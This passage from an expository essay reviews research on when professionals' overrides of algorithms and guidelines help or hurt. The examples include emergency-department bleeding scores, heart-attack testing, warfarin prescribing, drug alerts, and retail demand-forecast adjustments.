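Skill also affects a radiologist's threshold for diagnosis. The radiologists seem to regard missing pneumonia as worse than a false alarm, so those who are less sure of what they see sensibly diagnose it in more patients. If a hospital made them all diagnose at the same rate, the less skilled ones would miss more cases. Chan and colleagues therefore estimate that improving skill would do more good than imposing a uniform guideline.

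The same logic applies to disagreements with an AI. A radiologist who often diagnoses a clot when the software finds none may be compensating for her difficulty in seeing clots, and her caution may be reasonable even though she is poor at choosing which scans to override. Limiting her overrides would reduce false alarms but might also increase missed clots. Better training, or sending difficult scans to a colleague, could reduce both.

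Chan and colleagues warn that studies that rely on how cases are assigned to different decision-makers can be badly misleading if they ignore differences in skill. Their findings give a specific reason to worry about Angelova and colleagues' extrapolation, which makes the algorithm look too good if the more lenient judges are also more skilled. That would happen if judges think releasing a dangerous person is worse than detaining a safe one, because less skilled judges would then tend to detain more people.

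## Emergency doctors who depart from scores and guidelines

Unlike a radiologist reading a scan, an emergency doctor can question and examine the patient, and so may learn facts that a risk score doesn't include. The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, to estimate how dangerous a case of stomach or bowel bleeding is. It leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, so a doctor who learns that a patient takes them may have a good reason to depart from the score. Alur and colleagues tested whether doctors' decisions contain useful information that is missing from the score.

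### Swapping decisions between matched patients

The test pairs patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible. If a doctor used only those facts, chance would determine which of the two she admitted, so swapping the two decisions would not make them less accurate on average. Swapping them would usually make them less accurate if she knew something more.

Take four pairs, and count a mistake whenever a doctor admits someone who has no adverse outcome or sends home someone who does:

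| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Mistakes | Mistakes if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted, adverse outcome | Sent home, no adverse outcome | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Admitted, adverse outcome | Sent home, no adverse outcome | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Admitted, adverse outcome | Sent home, no adverse outcome | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Admitted, adverse outcome | Admitted, no adverse outcome | 1 | 1 |

The real decisions contain one mistake. We then toss a coin for each pair, swap its two decisions if the coin lands heads, and count the mistakes again. Swapping pair 4 changes nothing, because both patients were admitted. The other three pairs give eight equally likely results: one with 1 mistake, three with 3, three with 5, and one with 7. The shuffled decisions therefore do as well as the real ones one time in eight and never do better.

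The researchers repeat the shuffling $K$ times. If $F(D_0)$ is the number of mistakes in the real data and $F(D_k)$ the number in the $k$th shuffled version, the p-value is roughly

$$\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[F(D_k) < F(D_0)\right],$$

with a coin toss to settle each tie. In the example it comes to about 6%, so four pairs are too few to be convincing.

A swap never changes how many patients are admitted, so a doctor can't pass the test just by being more cautious than the score. The result also doesn't depend on the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake, because any swap that changes the number of mistakes adds or removes one of each kind.

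### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018, with 1,000 rounds of shuffling:

| Pairs used | Swaps that would add mistakes | Swaps that would remove mistakes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

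The patients in each of the first 1,000 pairs had identical values for all nine facts. Only 44 of those pairs affected the result, because in the rest the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In nearly all of those 44, the doctors had admitted the right patient. The last row is a little less reliable because 265 of its pairs were not exact matches, so the doctors could have been responding to recorded differences.

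An adverse outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. This definition gives every patient an outcome, which eases the selective labels problem. Alur and colleagues add that a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs urgent treatment.

That separation helps, but the specialist sees only patients whom the emergency doctor has admitted. Suppose two identical patients would both receive urgent treatment if admitted, and the doctor sends one home, where the bleeding stops by itself. The records then show an adverse outcome only for the admitted patient, as if the doctor had correctly identified who was at greater risk. This could account for some of the 42 swaps. However, most people with a serious bleed would presumably come back, and counting readmissions only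 for people sent home makes the doctors' decisions look worse.

If the result is right, the doctors knew something that the nine facts omit. It doesn't follow that they made better decisions than the score:

| Who gets admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Share admitted among those with an adverse outcome | Share sent home among those without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 99% | 24% |
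| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

Under the guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Sending these patients home and admitting everyone else would have been correct for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors' decisions. Much of this gap arises because the doctors had a lower threshold for admission and so admitted more people. A rough interpolation between the second and third rows suggests that the score would have done about as well as the doctors at the same admission rate. Since the doctors had extra information, they probably used the recorded facts less well than the score does.

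The result also does not rule out an algorithm that could replace what the doctors knew. For example, an algorithm could use the exact haemoglobin level, which the score reduces to bands, and the many facts in a hospital's records besides these nine. Alur and colleagues found similar results with other definitions of the inputs. Doctors may also have decided without calculating the score, in which case they were not overriding it.

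### Finding the patients for whom a doctor's view helps

The swap test can show that doctors add information, but not for which patients. Looking at each combination of the nine facts separately is hopeless, because a sample of 2,893 of these patients contains 669 combinations, most of them shared by only a handful of people. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a later paper from the same group, uses broader groups instead. A group $S$ qualifies if no algorithm $f$ of a chosen type can predict outcomes much better than chance within it:

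$$\left|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)\right| \leq \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is small. If the doctors' decisions still track outcomes inside such a group, they add something that no algorithm of that type could.

Suppose 100 patients form one of these groups, and 40 have an adverse outcome. The best an algorithm can do is predict a 40% risk for everyone. A doctor admits 60 of them, of whom 32 have an adverse outcome, and sends home 40, of whom 8 do. Her decisions justify predictions of 53% for the first set and 20% for the second, which cut the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.213. In general, the reduction is

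$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, D)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} \;\geq\; 4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, D)^2,$$

because the variance of a yes-or-no decision $D$ can't exceed one quarter. The paper proves that this simple correction beats every algorithm of the chosen type by at least the amount on the right, apart from a small error that depends on $\alpha$.

For the bleeding patients, the researchers considered all decision trees with up to three levels of questions, which produced seven groups. Doctors' decisions still seemed to correlate with outcomes within these groups. But on 724 patients the researchers had set aside for testing, adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a reduction that could be due to chance.

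They also considered policies that, for each group, admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the choice to the doctor. One policy consults doctors about a single group and automates the other 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of patients with an adverse outcome and 53.6% of those without, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors. Admitting everyone who scores above 2, without consulting a doctor, gives about 97% and 57%, so most of the gain comes from admitting fewer people. The researchers also singled out this policy from among 2,187 using results for the same 724 patients, so its performance may be overstated. It falls short of guidelines that expect such rules to identify 99% of patients with an adverse outcome.

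The method gave clearer evidence when applied to chest X-rays. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 images. The radiologists were no better on average at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms flagged the same 148 patients as having the condition, and one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of those who didn't have it and still recognised 84% of those who did. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they were reading the image differently rather than using private information. The comparison uses the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and their underlying probabilities might also have separated some of these patients.

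The same paper considers how overrides should affect the design of a score. One doctor might ignore a score for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients aged 65 and over. Each needs a score that works well for their remaining patients, but a hospital can't build a different score for every doctor. Alur and colleagues prove that a single score can be nearly the best of its type for all of them, provided that simple rules based on recorded facts describe when each doctor ignores it. The result does not cover a doctor who overrides the score because of something only she noticed.

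### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) compares emergency doctors' decisions to test for a heart attack with an algorithm's predictions. The doctors never saw the predictions, so their decisions were not overrides. The study shows what doctors know and what they overlook when they decide on their own.

The data cover 246,265 visits to a leading US hospital. In 2.9% of them, doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the heart's arteries. The algorithm used thousands of recorded facts to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blocked artery.

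Over-testing is the easier mistake to detect, because every test has a result. Among tested patients, testing the fifth with the lowest predicted risk cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, compared with $46,000 for the fifth with the highest. 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

Many patients with a high predicted risk were not tested, so nobody knows what their tests would have found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer chose not to use the algorithm's predictions in place of the missing results. Taken at face value, the predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among high-risk untested patients, an implausible number in a sample where doctors had found only 266.

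The researchers could also identify some of the information the algorithm lacked. Doctors often see an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the main algorithm did not use it. When the researchers added the ECG for patients who had one, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones. Doctors therefore had good reason to leave some apparently high-risk patients untested. This is unusually concrete evidence that doctors had useful information the algorithm lacked, though a better algorithm could use the ECG too.

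To find out whether doctors had also made mistakes, the researchers looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the chance of a serious cardiac event or death in that time is above 2%. Among untested patients whose predicted risk matched that of the riskiest fifth of tested patients, 8.3% had such an event or died. Because these are actual outcomes, no private information about risk could justify leaving the group as a whole untested.

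If doctors recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. In the highest-risk group, untested patients who had not received an ECG had an event rate of 4.3%, so doctors had missed many people. Their suspicions were still informative, because this rate was lower than the 7.5% for all untested patients in the group.

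A high event rate does not prove that testing would have helped, since some patients may have died of something else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared shifts in which doctors tested more patients with shifts in which they tested fewer. More testing made no detectable difference on average, but high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year.

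The direction of this result is more believable than its size. In one example from the study, staff tested 19.9% of high-risk patients on the highest-testing shifts and 16.8% on the lowest-testing ones. If testing alone explained the fall in deaths, about four in five of the extra tests would have had to save a life. A different calculation in the study gives much larger differences between shifts, which would make the effect more plausible. If the differences are not that large, chance may have inflated the effect, or the staff who tested more may have provided better care in other ways.

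Financial incentives could explain why doctors order too many tests, but not why they also miss high-risk patients. Doctors seem to make both errors partly because they use too few of the recorded facts. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom they tested, while one with 224 best predicted who had a blockage. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Ordering fewer tests across the board would not fix this, because hospitals that test less also miss more high-risk patients.

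### Departures from a stroke guideline

A doctor may also depart from a guideline because she expects a treatment to help one patient more than another with the same risk. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied this in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes about five times as likely. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents about two-thirds of those strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding.

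In 2006, the American College of Cardiology issued the first guideline that based treatment on the CHADS2 score. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. Doctors calculated the score themselves, so no machine displayed a recommendation for them to override. Researchers searched the notes of nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system to find when each first mentioned the score. After that first mention, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring ones. But even doctors who knew about the score departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

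To check whether these departures made sense, the researchers estimated how much different patients benefit from warfarin. They used eight randomised trials, which avoid the problem of doctors choosing whom to treat. The drug prevented about 3 strokes per 100 patients at the 10th percentile of benefit and 6 at the 90th. The score explained only about half of this variation, so a well-informed doctor could have improved on it.

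Doctors in the veterans' system did not. The 113,000 patients in the study would have done about as well if chance had decided who received warfarin. The researchers simulated three alternatives:

| Change | Additional strokes prevented per major bleed caused |
|---|---|
| Every doctor knows the score | 1% |
| The same number of treatments, given to the highest scorers | 14% |
| Strict use of a new guideline based on all the trial evidence | 22% |

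The second row is the fairest test of the departures because it holds the number of treatments constant, much as the mid-Atlantic bail study held the release rate constant. The abstract's claim that stricter adherence could prevent 22% more strokes is about adherence to the new guideline, which the doctors did not have.

These figures assume that the trial results apply to the veterans and that doctors had no useful information that the trials left out. The researchers added data on patients' risk of falls and bleeding and on how reliably they took their medicine. These data explained very little of the doctors' choices, which is some reassurance. But the trials gave no conclusive evidence about which patients are more likely to bleed because of warfarin, so the figures can reflect little of any benefit from doctors avoiding bleeds.

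In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues note that trials usually exclude higher-risk patients and that guidelines often don't cover complicated cases. A doctor who withholds warfarin from a frail 85-year-old with several illnesses may be right, even though the trials suggest that an average patient with the same score would benefit. The study is good evidence that doctors' choices did not follow the differences in benefit that trials can measure, but weaker evidence that each departure from the guidelines was a mistake.

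### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software often warns doctors about a drug as they prescribe it, and a doctor who prescribes it anyway overrides the alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. High rates may mean that the alerts are poor or that doctors have stopped reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may also reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision.

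More detailed records can help narrow down the reasons. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024 about patients whose genes may make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 60% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before and 4% when the patient had not.

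This pattern suggests that the doctors were not dismissing alerts automatically. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. But past use was in the records, so the software could have considered it too. Like the judge who improved on a crude bail score, the doctors may have added information that the alert left out but that was already in the available data. Past use also does not prove that the drug is safe, because a painkiller can cause harm after months without trouble.

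These figures count overrides and don't include patient outcomes. Even with outcomes, the selective labels problem would remain, because doctors who accept an alert usually don't give the drug, so we can't see how those patients would have done on it. If patients do well after an override, the doctor may have recognised an exception, or the alert may be too cautious for nearly everyone.

Making alerts harder to override has risks too. The systematic review describes an alert that came close to blocking prescriptions outright and caused clinically important delays in treatment. At least some of the overrides it discouraged would probably have helped patients.

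## Retail buyers and demand planners, whose outcomes can be seen

Unlike drug alerts, sales forecasts mostly avoid the selective labels problem. Software predicts how many units of a product will sell next month, a demand planner may change the number, and after the month ends the company can compare both numbers with actual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of them, adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, and downward adjustments helped more often than upward ones.

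### Scoring a single override

Let $S$ be the software's forecast, $A$ the planner's adjusted forecast and $Y$ the number of units sold. The value of the adjustment is the reduction in error,

$$|S-Y| - |A-Y|.$$

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives the example in the first row below. The planner raises the forecast from 600 to 650 units, and the company sells 580. The error grows from 20 units to 70, or from 3% of sales to 12%. The other rows are hypothetical.

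| Software | Planner | Sales | Software's error | Planner's error | Value of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| 600 | 650 | 620 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 600 | 900 | 850 | 250 | 50 | +200 |

In the second row, the planner was right that the software's forecast was too low but raised it too far. A change in the right direction improves accuracy only if it is less than twice the change needed. The third row might show a promotion that the planner knew about but the software's data did not include.

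A bail court could not calculate such a score for a harsh override. A single score may be mostly luck, but a company can average a planner's scores over hundreds of products. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a planning system for drug sales, recommends keeping every version of a forecast so the company can measure what each stage added. It also warns against simply ranking the people who review forecasts, because some may get harder cases.

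### Raising and lowering forecasts

A working-paper version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives detailed results for three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts. The table shows average errors as a percentage of sales, leaving out the most extreme cases:

| Adjusted forecasts | Software | Planner | Repeating the last period's sales |
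|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised (4,013) | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers, lowered (3,392) | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer, raised (3,049) | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
| Retailer, lowered (2,409) | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

The manufacturers' upward changes look harmful on average, but the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad changes accounts for much of the harm. Percentage errors also make high forecasts look worse than low ones, because a forecast can't be more than 100% too low, but a forecast of 60 for a product that sells 10 is 500% too high. This asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, because 34% of the manufacturers' upward changes were in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of their downward ones. Fildes and colleagues attribute the harmful upward changes to optimism.

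Fildes and Goodwin say that banning upward changes at the manufacturers would have increased the improvement in average error from 3.6 percentage points to more than 20. But the larger figure seems to be an average over the downward changes alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners adjusted, the improvement would have been about 9 points.

### Why large changes do better

Fildes and Goodwin argue that making a large change to a forecast takes courage, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners do it mainly when they have reliable information, such as news of a coming promotion. Planners may make small changes because their information is unreliable, or to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early, before they tire.

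Larger changes at the manufacturers were more often in the right direction, which fits this account. Among upward changes, 74% of the larger ones were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. But Fildes and colleagues used the size of a change as a stand-in for the quality of the planner's information. They could not check the planners' reasons because none of the four companies recorded them effectively.

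Stopping planners from making small changes might not help much. When Fildes and colleagues simulated cancelling the smaller half of the manufacturers' changes in later data, the average error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward changes and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. Many small changes were in the right direction but not large enough.

Planners might also have improved on the software because the software was poor. The companies extrapolated from past sales with simple, poorly tuned methods. At the retailer, using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have been more accurate than the planners' forecasts, even when they lowered the software's numbers, so their improvement on the software is weak evidence of private information. The manufacturers' downward changes are stronger evidence because they beat both the software and the previous month's sales by a wide margin.

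Even so, planners could have reduced their errors by making better use of numbers their companies already had. Fildes and colleagues tested whether the software's forecast, recent sales and recent errors could predict the errors that remained after planners adjusted the forecast. These numbers explained 8% to 25% of the variation in the remaining errors at the manufacturers and 41% to 77% at the retailer.

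### Forecasts that were really stock levels

Fildes and Goodwin found that when the retailer's planners raised forecasts, they were often trying to set a stock level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than predict sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, a planner might enter 550 to avoid running out. These increases look terrible when judged as sales predictions, but a forecast made for this purpose should usually be too high, so counting the excess as an error is unfair. The same omitted-payoff problem arises in Virginia's sentencing decisions.

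But the planners called these numbers "forecasts", which could mislead colleagues. They had also never worked out how often the company should accept running out of a product, so researchers can't say whether 550 was a sensible choice.

### Demand that nobody records

Sales also understate demand when a product runs out. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) notes this problem in records of contraceptive use. The problem matters for scoring overrides because a planner's forecast can determine how much the company stocks.

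Suppose the software predicts 600 sales and the planner lowers the forecast to 500. The company stocks 500 units and sells them all, although customers wanted 600. Compared with recorded sales, the planner's forecast has no error and the software's is off by 100, even though the software predicted demand correctly. Raising a forecast can't cause this distortion, because extra stock doesn't hide demand. Some of the apparent advantage of downward changes could therefore come from shortages, though spare stock would reduce the effect.

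Price overrides are even harder to evaluate, because nobody sees how much would have sold at the algorithm's price. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues use two field experiments to measure how managers' overrides of a pricing algorithm affect the business at Zalando, a large European online retailer.

### Telling planners how they did

Planners can learn from outcomes only if someone shows them the results. Fildes and colleagues found that the companies' software made it hard to see whether past adjustments had helped. Among the manufacturers, 33% of adjustments made in the month after a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction, about the same as the 32% for all adjustments.

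Feedback may not be enough to stop people from making unnecessary adjustments. Fildes and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making them even though a display showed that the adjustments reduced accuracy and cost them money.

### Merchants who keep products on the shelf

Greater accuracy does not guarantee higher profits, and a shop can't observe sales of a product it doesn't stock. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer that deals with both problems. A software tool recommended removing certain products from certain stores. Merchants, who manage the product range, could normally override it by keeping the products.

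The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, the company followed the tool in about 15% of the relevant stores, chosen at random, and let the merchant decide in the rest. The researchers compared profits after deducting the cost of holding stock. They also counted the value of leftover stock, so a removed product could still contribute to profit.

Suppose the tool recommends removing a brake part from 100 stores. The company removes it from 15, and the merchant keeps it in 50 of the other 85. Sales at those 50 stores show what the part earns when a merchant overrides the tool. The 35 stores where the merchant agreed to remove the part record no sales of it, so nobody learns whether removing it was a mistake. The experiment therefore measures the value of the power to override, but it can miss cases where the merchant should have used that power and didn't.

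Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by an average of 5.77%. They lowered profits on products with mature or declining sales but raised them on products with growing sales. The estimated gain on a growing product was roughly three times the loss on a mature or declining one, so growing products must have been a small minority for the average to be negative.

The difference between growing and other products is better supported than the average loss, which is only marginally significant in some of the study's checks. The gain on growing products remains clear in all of them, though it shrinks by about half or more when the researchers limit the influence of extreme profits. A plausible explanation is that past sales are a poor guide to a product that is taking off, while merchants may know why demand is rising. A company could use this finding by letting merchants override the tool only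 for growing products, even if it doesn't know what the merchants know.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found the opposite average effect in another experiment in car parts. Letting merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% compared with full automation.

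The results may differ because merchants intervened at different stages. In the 2020 experiment, they overruled the final decision, so they had to weigh likely sales against the cost of holding stock. In the 2025 experiment, they adjusted the demand estimate and left that calculation to the algorithm. But the earlier experiment covered only products that the tool recommended removing, and the tools may have differed too, so comparing the averages can't show whether the stage of intervention explains the difference.

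Kesavan and colleagues also separate the noise that merchants add from the errors they correct. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's forecast error and $\eta$ the merchant's change. The variance of the error after the change is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon+\eta)=\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta).$$

The $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$ term is the variation that merchants introduce. The covariance is negative if they tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The variance of the error falls only if

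$$\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)<-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\eta).$$

In the experiment, $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$ was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the variance of the error fell by 1,768. If the covariance had been −1,000, the changes would still have contained information, but the error variance would have risen by 361. Kesavan and colleagues interpret the negative covariance as private information, but merchants could also produce it by using recorded facts that the algorithm ignored.

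About two-thirds of the total gain from merchants' changes came from the 10% of products with the highest gross margins the year before, which accounted for 62% of all gross margin. The changes reduced profits for products in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom. Yet among products past the growth stage, merchants changed 79% of forecasts for low-margin products and 82% for high-margin ones.

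This concentration helps explain why accuracy and profit can diverge. For products past the growth stage, merchants' changes made almost no difference to average forecast accuracy, but they raised profits on the high-margin products among them. An average that counts every product equally may hardly change even when forecasts improve for the products that make the most money.

It also makes the size of the overall effect uncertain. Limiting the influence of the most extreme profits reduced the estimate to about a seventh of its size in checks without that limit, though the merchants' advantage remained statistically significant. As in the 2020 experiment, growing products benefited most, but they made up only 3% of the 17,476 products.

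### Newer evidence and better software

The pattern from the four companies largely held up when Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, examined a larger set of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only around half of products, and downward changes again worked better than upward ones. Planners made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors.

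It is less clear how much planners can add to a machine-learning forecast that already accounts for promotions and prices. At the companies in the 2009 study, a planner who raised a forecast because of a promotion would have had information the software lacked. If newer software already includes the promotion, the same change could count it twice. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes having a language model make the adjustments, with evidence for each one. Companies would then need to score the model's changes separately from the planners', preferably on the same products.
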